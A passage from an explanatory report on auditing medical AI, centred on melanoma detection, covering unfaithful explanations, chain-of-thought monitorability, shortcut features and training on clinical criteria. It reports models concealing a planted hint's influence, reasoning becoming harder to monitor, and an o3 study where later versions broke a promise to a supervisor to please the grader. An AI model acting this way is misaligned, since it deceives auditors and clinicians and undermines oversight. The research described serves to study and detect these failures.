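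They also report that removing facts corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right ones wrong, which they consider likely evidence of unfaithfulness. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because ChatGPT answered only 8 of the 100 questions wrongly, so a few corrections were enough to produce a high rate, and a model that is unsure of an answer may change it after any disturbance. Overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models when facts were missing.

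A more direct test changes the model's reasoning and leaves the question alone. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) tested medical models that read images by altering one clinical detail in a model's own reasoning, such as which side of the body a finding was on, so that anyone relying on the edited text would give a different answer. If the model's answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that text. But whether the answers followed the edits depended largely on how and where the researchers inserted them, so a score on such a test may partly reflect how the researchers set it up.

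### Planting a hint

The other common test adds something that should not affect the answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a hint to each question, a line saying that a particular option was correct. When the hint was right, all three models scored 99% or 100%. The table shows the results when the hint was wrong.

| Model | Chose the hinted answer | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
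| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

Developers train these models to follow instructions, so it isn't very surprising that they accepted a confident statement from the user. It matters more to an auditor that ChatGPT and Gemini usually didn't mention the hint and gave medical reasons for an answer they would not have chosen without it. Someone checking those reasons against a textbook would have missed the hint's influence. Claude mentioned the hint more often but followed it about as often as the others did. The researchers' automated search for mentions of the hint may have missed subtle ones.

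A hint test is informative only if the hint influences the model's answers. In another experiment, the researchers showed each model three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B, to see whether it would then favour B. The models wrongly chose B at most 2% of the time. None of them mentioned the position of the answers, but the position had hardly influenced their choices.

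The models in these experiments are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, includes a test in which health questions come with a patient's opinion. Over many runs, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, while the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Yet Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor who read only the reasoning might therefore miss an influence mentioned in the final answer.

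Such hints are common in clinics. A referral letter for the 4-millimetre mole might include "probably harmless", or the patient might write that the mole has always been there. An auditor can submit the same photograph with and without the remark. If the verdict changes but the AI cites only the mole's symmetry and even colour, its explanation has left out the remark's influence.

### Explanations of medical images

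Models that read images can also give unfaithful explanations by describing things they did not use or see. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions about chest X-rays. They made controlled changes to the text or the image and scored the explanations on clinical fidelity, whether they identified what had influenced the answer, and whether their confidence was appropriate.

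Four radiologists checked the scoring method. Their ratings agreed with it well on attribution (a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement), moderately on fidelity (0.39) and barely on confidence (0.09). These figures were within the range of the radiologists' agreement with one another, so at least one pair of radiologists had a correlation of 0.09 or lower on confidence. The attribution scores are the most trustworthy of the three and the most relevant to faithfulness.

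Some of the open-source models answered as accurately as the proprietary ones, yet the open-source models scored 1.4% on attribution and the proprietary models 25.0%, which is still low. The gap in clinical fidelity was much smaller, at 31.7% for the open-source models and 36.1% for the proprietary ones. A model can therefore answer accurately but explain its answers poorly, and a clinic that chose a model for its accuracy could get explanations that are almost useless to an auditor.

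Moll and colleagues also found that even when an explanation mentioned a planted cue, the rest of it wasn't necessarily based on the image. Adding text changed the explanations more than changing the image did. If skin models behave the same way, a note mentioning an irregular border could affect the explanation more than an irregular border in the photograph.

A cruder test is to remove or replace the image. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist gave medical models the right image, a blank one or one from another case. They counted how often a model described visual findings even though its answer was the same whatever image it received. According to Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, the researchers' own summary, training the models on correct answers made them more accurate but less reliant on the images. The models could apparently answer many questions from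 patterns in the wording. An auditor could give a melanoma chatbot a blank picture in a few minutes. If the reply mentioned an irregular border, the chatbot would be describing something that wasn't in the picture.

### Auditing the computation

Most specialised skin classifiers produce only a score, with no written reasoning to audit. An auditor can still alter the image to find out what influences the score. Alex DeGrave and colleagues at the University of Washington and Stanford did this on a large scale with five classifiers. Two came from smartphone apps, two from academic research, and one imitated the winning entry in a competition.

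In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues describe training an image generator alongside each classifier. From one photograph, the generator made a version that the classifier classified as benign and another that it classified as malignant. Training rewarded the generator for making realistic images that stayed close to the original and produced the intended verdict. The researchers also adjusted the training so that the generator would alter only features that affected the verdict.

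Two dermatologists then examined the pairs, of which there were thousands, without knowing which image the classifier had called malignant. Each dermatologist decided which image looked more like melanoma and listed the differences in their own words. The main findings were:

| Feature | Typical effect on the verdict | Established sign for dermatologists? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma | Yes |
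| More colours in the lesion | Towards melanoma | Yes |
| Atypical pigment network | Towards melanoma in three classifiers | Yes |
| Blue-white veil | Towards melanoma, mainly in one classifier | Yes |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Depended on the classifier | No |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Towards benign in dermatoscope images | No |
| More textured surrounding skin | Towards benign in two classifiers | No |
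| Darker surrounding skin | Towards melanoma in ordinary photographs | No |

A darker lesion was the most common difference, appearing in most of the pairs. The differences only partly matched ABCDE. Colour influenced all five classifiers, but asymmetry was not among the ten most prominent features for either type of image, and uneven borders stood out for only one classifier. The classifiers may still have used shape, because the generator had to stay close to the original photograph, and colours may have been easier to alter than outlines.

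The researchers checked one finding directly by changing the tint of 20,260 dermatoscope images. Pinker images made one classifier, DeepDerm, more likely to call a lesion benign, lowering its average score by up to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same change made Scanoma, one of the phone apps, more likely to call it malignant. Changing an image's tint doesn't change how dangerous the lesion is, so the computation was clearly at fault here.

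Other unfamiliar features are harder to judge. Brown spots on the surrounding skin appear in no established melanoma guideline, but they can indicate years of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma. Hair and skin texture may show where on the body a mole is. An auditor who found that a classifier used any of these features would need to know whether they helped predict melanoma in the clinic's own patients.

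The audit also helped to explain mistakes. Scanoma flagged one harmless lesion because it was dark and had an atypical pigment network, and the dermatologists among the researchers said they would have biopsied it too. It flagged another harmless lesion partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves, and only this second error suggests that the classifier needs repair.

Scanoma also agreed most with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked more malignant, even though some other classifiers were more accurate. This agreement was therefore a poor guide to which classifier was most accurate.

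With this method, the dermatologists could report only differences that they noticed and could describe. It also couldn't distinguish a patient's skin tone from dim lighting, and the number of pairs in which a feature changed doesn't show how strongly it affected the score. But the evidence doesn't depend on an explanation generated by the classifier. For the 4-millimetre mole, an auditor could ask what has to change before the AI clears it. The answer would be reassuring if it was the removal of an odd structure at the edge, but not if it was slightly pinker skin around the mole.

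### ABCDE scores attached to a verdict

Some developers try to make a classifier easier to audit by displaying ABCDE scores next to its diagnosis. *MelanomaNet* (Ilyosbekov, 2025) describes a system that sorts dermatoscope images into eight diagnoses. It classified 85.6% of the test images correctly and detected 74.5% of the melanomas. A separate program outlines the lesion and measures its asymmetry, border, colours and diameter, but it can't measure evolution because each lesion has only one image.

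The program works from the image and has no access to the classifier's calculations. Deleting it would not change any verdict, so its scores accompany the verdicts but don't explain them. Two of Ilyosbekov's examples show the difference.

| | First lesion | Second lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry (flagged above 0.3) | 0.026 | 0.12 |
| Border irregularity (flagged above 0.4) | 0.116 | 0.26 |
| Colours (flagged above 3) | 6 | 6 |
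| Diameter (flagged above 114 pixels) | 213 | 409 |
| Number of flags | 2 | 2 |
| Classifier's verdict | Harmless mole, 94% confident | Melanoma, 100% confident |

The classifier correctly called one lesion harmless and the other melanoma. Both lesions have the same two flags, so the flags can't explain the different verdicts. The diameters differ, but they are given in pixels, which depend on the magnification and can't be compared with the 6-millimetre criterion.

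MelanomaNet also produces concept scores, which do use the classifier's internal features. They estimate whether a sign such as "many colours" makes the classifier more or less confident in its verdict. For the melanoma, large diameter strongly supported the verdict (+5.32) and many colours counted slightly against it (−0.74). The ABCDE program had flagged the lesion's six colours as a warning sign. A doctor who saw only the flags would naturally assume that the colours had raised the classifier's confidence, whereas the concept score suggests they slightly lowered it.

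The system also displays a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the verdict. On average, the maps showed moderate attention to the lesion and its border. But Su-In Lee, who co-led the audit of the five classifiers, points out in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* that such maps don't capture overlapping textures and tones. You can't tell from a bright patch over a mole whether the classifier responded to its colour or its shape. Ilyosbekov acknowledges that these tools "cannot guarantee that the model's internal reasoning truly follows clinical logic."

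A clinic could still use the ABCDE scores to choose cases for review, as long as nobody presents them as the classifier's reasons. The scores would be the reasons only if the system calculated its verdict from them.

### Reading the reasoning of newer models

Recent language models often write a chain of thought, a long working text, before they answer. There is good reason to expect this text to be more informative than an explanation written afterwards. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), the design behind nearly all leading models requires any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps to pass through the written text at some point. A model working through a complicated case therefore has to use what it writes, although people may not be able to understand the text.

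An AI may not need a series of written steps to judge one photograph. Specialised classifiers judge moles without writing anything, so a language model might also settle on "melanoma" first and write about the asymmetry and border afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) makes the same distinction about safety, stating that reading the chain of thought works best against harms that require complex reasoning and fails to catch harms that don't. An auditor would probably learn more from the stated reasoning when an AI combines a photograph with a long medical history than when it looks at a single mole.

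In Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, the two researchers distinguish three ways in which this text can mislead, each of which needs its own test:

- The model may have settled on the answer already and written a justification for it. Planted hints can expose this.
- The model may need to write the text in order to compute the answer, although the words don't describe the computation. Researchers can alter or remove parts of the text and see whether performance suffers as expected.
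- The model may encode information in its choice of words. Researchers can paraphrase the text, and if performance drops, the exact wording was doing hidden work.

Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to mid-October 2026 and found that none had reported a full set of these tests. Anthropic's internal evaluations still found unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. All three had reported that the reasoning of some of their newest models was becoming harder to monitor.

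OpenAI has published the most detail about this decline. It had a second model read Astra's reasoning and answer questions about what Astra had done. The second model did worse than with GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote shorter and less informative reasoning, and sometimes almost none. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. Reading the reasoning still worked substantially better than looking only at actions and answers, as OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* had found for earlier models. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra concludes that auditors also need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

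Training can make stated reasoning a worse guide to how an AI decided. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks compliant can change what it writes without changing what it does. Davies and Bearman warn that this can also happen when developers penalise particular content in a model's reasoning.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, did this with a model that had analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. They fed the model's reasoning back into it and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from the activations whether the reasoning included a given step, such as identifying a flaw. The probes did well, but so did classifiers that read only the text. The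 probes may therefore have detected what the model had just read, and their success doesn't show that the step contributed to the answer.

The researchers then held constant the component of the activations that their probe associated with identifying a flaw, and the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. Holding randomly chosen components constant changed between 5 and 11 verdicts. This is some evidence that the component affected the verdict, but a modest effect in one model does not provide a readable account of how it decided.

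Even a faithful account of a model's reasoning can be wrong, and a reader may not notice. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three language models the code, a model's reasoning and answer, and a reference answer, and asked whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury matched the human label 42% of the time, whereas labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%. Across analyses by three models, the jury recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect ones. One model claimed that certain characters in a piece of text would make a program overflow its memory. All the jurors accepted the claim, but two human reviewers rejected it because the program would have stopped reading at those characters.

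The results were reversed in a second study, which used factual questions with hints from a supposed authority. A monitor correctly identified which answers the hints had changed, but seven analyses of the model's activations failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the changes. A simple rule based only on the final answers did as well as the monitor, so reading the reasoning gave the auditor no measurable advantage. A melanoma clinic could run the same kind of check by comparing the AI's verdicts with and without a planted remark, even if no one can read its reasoning.

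## What training on human criteria does to accuracy

Developers who want an AI's reasons to match a clinician's can train it on the clinician's criteria. This might also make the AI more accurate, because guidelines and textbooks contain knowledge it may lack, or less accurate, because it would learn the criteria's gaps too. Researchers have tried this with several medical models since 2025. The results depend heavily on how the criteria enter training and on who decided which test answers were correct.

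### A reward for following a guideline

Bhatt and Zitnik (2026) describe a training method called GuIDER in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*. They trained a language model mainly on MedGUIDE, a set of multiple-choice questions about cancer patients drawn from treatment guidelines. Each case has one annotated path through the guideline, a short list of steps such as "relapse after treatment" and "poor general condition" that leads to a recommendation.

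Bhatt and Zitnik see two problems with simply rewarding a model for following that path. First, several valid paths can lead to the same answer. NICE accepts either a checklist score or a dermatoscope finding as a reason for referral, so a model rewarded for using only one of these would lose marks for sound reasoning that used the other. Second, a model can follow a guideline faithfully and still give a wrong answer, just as a doctor can correctly score a small melanoma at 0 and wrongly call it harmless.

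GuIDER tackles the first problem by comparing the model's path with several others. The model plays two roles. In one, it writes four plausible guideline paths for the case. In the other, it writes its own path and final answer without seeing those four. A program then calculates the reward:

- Each of the four paths gets a coverage score, s, which depends on the share of the annotated steps it includes.
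- Each also gets a weight, w, which rises steeply with its coverage. The weights add up to 1.
- The program measures the overlap, J, between the model's own path and each of the four. J is the number of words that appear in both paths, divided by the number that appear in either.

path score = the sum over the four paths of w × s × J

reward = 1 + 0.2 × path score if the final answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

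Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two comparison paths and that s is the share of annotated steps each one includes. One path includes every step (s = 1) and the other includes half (s = 0.5), so the researchers' settings give them weights of about 0.92 and 0.08. If the model's own path has an overlap of 0.5 with the first and 0.8 with the second, its path score is 0.92 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 0.49. A right answer then earns about 1.10. GuIDER deals with the second problem by giving a wrong answer nothing, however closely the path follows the guideline.

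The bonus can affect what the model learns even though it looks small, because training compares four attempts at the same case with one another. If all four answers are right, only the path scores separate them, so training reinforces the reasoning closest to the guideline.

GuIDER gives a comparison path more weight the more it covers the single annotated path, so a valid path that takes a different route counts for little. Counting shared words is also a crude way to measure coverage. "Irregular border" and "uneven edge" mean the same thing but have no words in common, and Bhatt and Zitnik acknowledge that their measure can miss such matches.

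The paper compared GuIDER with other ways of training Qwen3-14B. A second language model judged how well each version's reasoning followed the guideline.

| Training | Accuracy | Guideline adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Imitating right answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| The same, then rewards for right answers | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Imitating answers and annotated paths | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| The same, then rewards for both | 68.2 | 71.6 |
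| GuIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Teaching the model to copy one path per case made its reasoning much more faithful to the guideline but lowered its accuracy by 14 points, and later rewards recovered only about 4 of them. GuIDER avoided this loss and was 2.4 points more accurate than training on answers alone. Bhatt and Zitnik emphasise a larger, 3.3-point lead over the best of three rival methods that also reward medical reasoning. But training on answers alone is the harder comparison, because it was more accurate than all three rivals.

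Whether the guideline helped depended on the number of comparison paths. With one path, accuracy was 77.1, worse than training on answers alone. It rose to 80.3 with two paths and 82.5 with four, but did not improve further with six or eight. Accuracy also varied with the length of the comparison paths, from 77.2 when they had at most two steps to about 82 with four and 80.5 with eight.

These tests leave some doubt about why GuIDER works. Bhatt and Zitnik did not try rewarding good paths regardless of the answer, so it is unclear how much requiring a right answer contributes. The model also practises the annotated paths in its other role throughout training, so some of the gain may come from this extra practice with the guidelines and not from the reward.

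### When the guideline sets the right answers

In MedGUIDE, the right answer is the treatment the guideline recommends. A model that has learned the guideline will score well whether or not that treatment is best for the patient. Bhatt and Zitnik's three other tests also compare the model with guidelines or recommendations based on them. An AI tested this way on the melanoma checklist could get full marks and still miss every melanoma that scores below 3.

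GuIDER may also have learned something narrow. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger general model without this training, scored 70.0 on MedGUIDE, well below GuIDER. But on RealMedQA, which compares answers with NICE recommendations, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.8 out of 5 and GuIDER scored 1.9.

Criteria and marks are linked even more closely in VerClin, a system that Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026) present in *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints*. VerClin doesn't train the model. It turns each guideline into a formal rule with trigger conditions and exclusions, and a program checks the rules against the patient's details. The program treats missing information as unknown, not as a "no".

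In the researchers' invented example, a man with chest tightness has a normal first blood test for heart damage. He has also just taken a 13-hour flight and has a sore calf, which could point to a blood clot. The normal test doesn't cancel the rule about clots, so the warning remains. Several language models, acting as specialists, then decide which triggered rules apply, and GPT-5.2 writes the reply, though nothing forces it to follow the rules.

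| Test | GPT-5.2 alone | With relevant guideline passages | With VerClin |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 37.6 | 45.7 | 50.4 |
| HealthBench Professional | 41.2 | 69.9 | 74.4 |
| Part of LLMEval-Med | 79.6 | 90.5 | 90.5 |

Most of the improvement came from giving the model the guideline text. The formal rules added 4 to 5 points on two tests and nothing on the third. Even that gain is hard to interpret as better medicine. Fan and colleagues extracted the guidelines from HealthBench's marking criteria, leaving out the test cases, and then corrected their rules by studying failures on the same benchmarks they used for the final scores. They acknowledge that the results show performance fitted to those benchmarks.

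### Criteria for skin lesions

Two projects tested criteria on skin images with recorded diagnoses, so a model could not score well just by agreeing with a guideline. *Skin-R1* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) took its criteria from a dermatology textbook and turned 220 of the book's illustrated cases into 2,020 short examples of diagnostic reasoning. Many of these explain how to tell a disease from others that look like it. A model first learned to imitate the examples, then trained on larger image collections using reinforcement learning. In this second stage, it earned points for the diagnosis, for recognising malignant lesions and for using the required format, but not for the quality of its reasoning.

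| Training | Collections used in training | Other collections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 50.3% |
| Textbook reasoning | 47.4% | 51.5% |
| Rewards | 58.4% | 56.7% |
| Textbook reasoning, then rewards | 63.9% | 71.7% |

Textbook reasoning did little by itself, but it made the later rewards far more effective. It raised accuracy by about 5 points on the familiar collections and 15 on the others. The second figure is better evidence because the researchers selected the wrong answer options for the familiar collections using the same classification of diseases that they used in training. However, the textbook stage lowered accuracy on one of the five other collections from 76% to 65%.

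Part of the benefit may come from the additional labelled pictures in the textbook stage rather than from clinical reasoning. The main comparisons do not include a model trained on those pictures with the diagnoses alone. Liu and colleagues mention that an earlier medical model, Med-R1, sometimes did better without any examples of reasoning, which they attribute to the poor quality of the examples available at the time.

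Ru, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DermoGPT*, came closer to rewarding a model for using a melanoma checklist. Their model first learned from about 646,000 examples that included descriptions of lesions, reasoning and diagnoses. It then earned a reward with four parts:

reward = right answer + closeness of the diagnosis + gate × agreement on features + correct format

For dermatoscope images, the features come from the dermoscopic seven-point checklist. The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the model's diagnosis gets closer to the right one, so the model gains little from listing the right features if it names an unrelated disease.

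The first stage of training raised diagnostic accuracy from 52.4% to 77.3% on familiar kinds of images and from 54.3% to 64.2% on less familiar ones. The reward then raised it only to 78.0% and 65.3%. Among the less familiar images, the largest improvement (from 65.9% to 68.6%) was on a collection that doctors had labelled with the checklist's features.

The reward improved the model's descriptions much more, raising its score for describing lesions in a structured form from 49.1 to 59.3. Removing the part of the reward for agreeing on features lowered that score to 48.1 but barely changed the scores for reasoning. Rewarding only right answers and correct format lowered the description score to 41.2, below its level before the rewards began. This supports the worry that training on results can damage a model's stated reasoning. But these tests of the reward's parts measured descriptions and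 reasoning, so they cannot show whether the checklist made the diagnoses more accurate.

### Rewarding good habits instead of a checklist

Criteria can also describe how to reason without specifying which findings matter. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models that search medical documents while answering questions. They rewarded the models for five steps of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, finding evidence, judging it, applying it to the patient and reviewing the conclusion. Clinicians helped draft 26 yes-or-no criteria, which the researchers narrowed to 15. A language model then marked each step against the relevant criteria.

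Zhang and colleagues tested two small models on seven sets of medical questions. With rewards for right answers alone, average accuracy was 41.0% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 56.5% for the 4-billion-parameter one. Adding rewards for the steps raised accuracy to 47.8% and 61.2%. When the researchers instead gave each attempt a single mark on the same criteria, accuracy was only 41.5% and 56.8%. They explain that a single mark can penalise a good early search for a poor conclusion later.

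More than half of the larger model's gain came from one set of medical calculation questions, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. On another set, accuracy fell from 66.1% to 63.5%. Most of the right answers come from exam-style questions and do not depend on whether the model followed the five steps, but some still reflect guidelines. In one question, a child with leprosy has only four skin patches, and the right answer is the standard two-drug treatment for cases with so few patches.

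Rewards like these also depend on a reliable grader. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes in medical reasoning and asked 20 models to find the faulty steps. The best scored 75.4% on a measure that counts both missed errors and false alarms. A model trained for the task scored 86.6% but missed nearly half of the errors that involved skipping a necessary step. In one example, the reasoning included an invented test result but still reached the right diagnosis, which GuIDER would have rewarded.

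The table compares each system with the closest version that lacked the criteria or used them less directly.

| System | Compared with | Change in points | Source of the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuIDER | Rewards for answers alone | +2.4 | Cancer guidelines |
| VerClin | Reading guideline passages | +4.7, +4.5 and 0 | Mostly marking criteria related to its guidelines |
| Skin-R1 | The same rewards without the textbook | About +5 and +15 | Recorded diagnoses |
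| DermoGPT | The same model before the rewards | +0.8 and +1.1 | Recorded diagnoses |
| FaithMed | Rewards for answers alone | +6.8 and +4.7 | Exam and calculation answers |

The rows use different scales, so their gains are not directly comparable. But DermoGPT, the only system here trained with a reward for using a melanoma checklist, has some of the smallest gains, and all of them may come from its reward for correct diagnoses.

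### Bringing in the criteria after training

A clinic also has preferences about mistakes, such as how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed cancer. Developers often build these preferences into training. In *Misaligned by Design*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found that this can backfire.

They trained networks to read chest X-rays for a user who considers a missed case of pneumonia 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Some networks learned with that weighting. Others learned without it, and the researchers adjusted their predictions afterwards. If a network puts the chance of pneumonia at q, the adjusted figure is

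99 × q / (99 × q + 1 − q)

A chance of 10% becomes 92%, and a chance of 50% becomes 99%.

Adjusting after training worked better even by the user's own standard. For pneumonia, the average weighted penalty was 0.749, compared with 0.805 for the networks trained with the weighting, and the value of the final decisions to the user was 5.8% higher. The penalty was also lower for three other chest conditions, but the decisions improved for only one and stayed about as good for the other two.

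Autor and colleagues explain that training has to teach a network both what to answer and how to tell patients apart. Weighting the training by the user's preferences gets the answers right but weakens the incentive to learn the differences. With the weighting, the network's best answer is 92% for a patient whose real chance is 10%, and 99% for one whose real chance is 50%. Because these answers are so close, the network gains little from learning to tell the two patients apart. The user's preferences still have to be included at some stage, because networks that were trained without the weighting and received no adjustment did worst.

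This experiment shows that building a sensible human aim into an AI's training can work against that aim. A melanoma clinic could instead ask its developer for the best possible risk estimates and apply its own cut-point to them. The experiment was about the consequences of mistakes, so it doesn't show that training an AI on the ABCDE criteria would make it less accurate.

Clinicians' guidelines can also be used after training. In *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate how well each step of an AI's diagnosis fitted the relevant guidelines. They then used cases with known answers to turn those ratings into a probability that the diagnosis was right. Choosing the best-rated of several attempts raised accuracy on three diseases from 55.6% to 77.5%. Ratings made without the guidelines did not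 reliably distinguish right diagnoses from wrong ones. In this method, past results determine how much the guidelines count, whereas GuIDER's developers chose the size of the bonus themselves.

### Learning what the grader wants

Any reward needs a grader, which may be a person, a program or another model. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether training teaches a model to favor its grader over the people it is meant to serve (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

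They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
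|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The researchers found the same trend, on average, in 14 coding tests where the grader and another authority preferred different code styles, though its strength varied between tests. When the documents gave two other authorities, such as users and developers, conflicting preferences, the model's choices changed comparatively little over training.

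These tests did not involve medicine, and the percentages are weak evidence about a finished product that has had safety training. But the researchers' explanation applies to any graded criterion. Working out what the grader likes is a strategy that earns rewards on many tasks, so more training gives a model more chances to learn it. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that such a model can look just like a well-behaved one while a grader is watching. Further training may then change only what the model believes the grader wants.

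Suppose a developer copied GuIDER's reward for melanoma and used the usual ABCDE signs as the annotated path for every melanoma. Given a symmetrical 4-millimetre melanoma with a smooth border, the AI would get 1 for the right diagnosis and a bonus for mentioning an irregular border, so it would get a higher reward for inventing an irregular border than for reporting the smooth one. DermoGPT's reward reduces this risk because it compares the features the model lists with those recorded for the same image.

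Rewarding only right answers would not remove the problem, since a grader has to decide which answers are right. But well-chosen words are less likely to get a wrong diagnosis rewarded if the grader checks it against a pathologist's report on the removed mole than if the grader is a language model judging the argument for it.

### Weak models and strong ones

Human criteria seem to help most when a model lacks knowledge and has few examples to learn from. FaithMed's rewards added more to the smaller of its two models. When both models were first trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, the gains from rewarding steps fell to 1.1 and 2.1 points. Without FaithMed's training, an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 60.7%, almost as much as the 4-billion-parameter model scored with it. For a rare cancer such as desmoplastic melanoma, a developer may have few images,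 so a textbook's description could help a lot.

A stronger model has less to gain from training on human criteria and may have more to lose. If it has already learned to recognise small melanomas by signs that ABCDE leaves out, rewarding it for ABCDE reasoning could make it rely less on those signs. The 14-point loss on MedGUIDE suggests that the risk is greatest when developers make the model copy the criteria. The risk should be smaller if they reward use of the criteria only when the diagnosis is right.

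There is a little evidence against such a ceiling. On a test with four possible diagnoses, DermoGPT was already more accurate than the dermatologists before it was trained with rewards, at 89.6% against 85%. That training raised its accuracy slightly, to 90.3%. But DermoGPT was also rewarded for correct diagnoses, which could have hidden a small loss of accuracy caused by the checklist.

None of these studies tested the case that matters most here, an AI that already finds melanoma better than the rule does. Researchers could train two copies of such an AI on the same moles and pathologists' diagnoses, but also reward one copy for ABCDE reasoning. They would compare the copies on new moles, counting small, symmetrical melanomas separately. Even if the two were equally accurate, the clinic might prefer the copy without the ABCDE training, because the rule would be a more independent check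 on that copy.

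## When results are missing, late or misleading

That comparison would need a pathologist's diagnosis for every mole, but an ordinary clinic gets one only for the moles it removes. Anyone who judges an AI by its results must rely on records that may be incomplete or wrong. The ABCDE criteria look like a useful fallback because an auditor can apply them without waiting for results.

### Ink, rulers and skin colour

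Surgeons often mark the skin around a mole before they remove it, so in photographs ink tends to appear beside moles that worried a doctor. An AI trained on these photographs can learn to treat the ink as a sign of cancer. The ink is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

Winkler and colleagues (2019) measured how surgical ink on the skin affects a commercial classifier's diagnostic performance by giving it images of the same 130 lesions without ink, with ink, and with the ink cropped out (*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Convolutional Neural Network*).

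| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| No ink | 95.7% | 84.1% |
| Ink | 100% | 45.8% |
| Ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% |

When there was ink in the photographs, false alarms among the 107 harmless moles rose from 17 to 58. An ordinary test could easily miss this problem. If most of the melanomas in a test collection have ink around them and most of the harmless moles don't, relying on the ink makes the AI look more accurate, and more photographs from the same clinic would have the same imbalance.

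Surgical markings are common in research data. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* tested an AI that judges whether a melanoma has grown into the deeper skin. The researchers kept images with these markings. They thought the ink mattered less in their study because every lesion needed removal, but acknowledged a theoretical risk that doctors had outlined the thicker melanomas more often.

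Rulers can have the same effect as ink. In *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (2018), Narla and colleagues reported that their classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, since doctors tend to measure the lesions that concern them. Body hair is another example. Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist who worked on the audit of five skin classifiers, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a training set might happen to include many melanomas on hairy skin. The audit found the opposite association, with hair making a benign verdict more likely, but either association could arise by accident.

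A rule audit might have caught the ink problem. Some of the 41 extra false alarms probably looked harmless by the ABCDE criteria, and a reviewer checking why the AI disagreed might have noticed that the moles all had ink around them. But when the ink is beside an obvious melanoma, the AI and the rule agree, so no one reviews the case. Photographing a few moles before and after marking them is quicker and identifies the cause.

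Poor accuracy on darker skin is harder to detect with a rule. In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) assembled 656 photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses to compare how three classifiers performed on light and dark skin. The figures below are the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen malignant lesion higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing would give 0.50.

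| Classifier | Lightest skin | Darkest skin |
|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| A classifier trained on the HAM10000 collection | 0.72 | 0.57 |

DeepDerm's classifications changed with the tint of a photograph, and it did no better than guessing on the darkest skin. Further training on the new images largely closed the performance gap between skin tones.

An overall average can hide an AI's poor performance on dark skin. Suppose an AI catches 90% of melanomas on light skin and 50% on dark skin, and 5% of the melanomas are on dark skin. Its overall sensitivity is 88%, which looks fine. Having a person apply a checklist wouldn't reliably expose the problem, because dermatologists who judged photographs were also less accurate on dark skin. Melanomas in people with dark skin are also more often on the palms or soles or under the nails, where the ABCDE criteria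 work less well. Researchers found the failure by using a better test set.

### Melanomas that nobody counts

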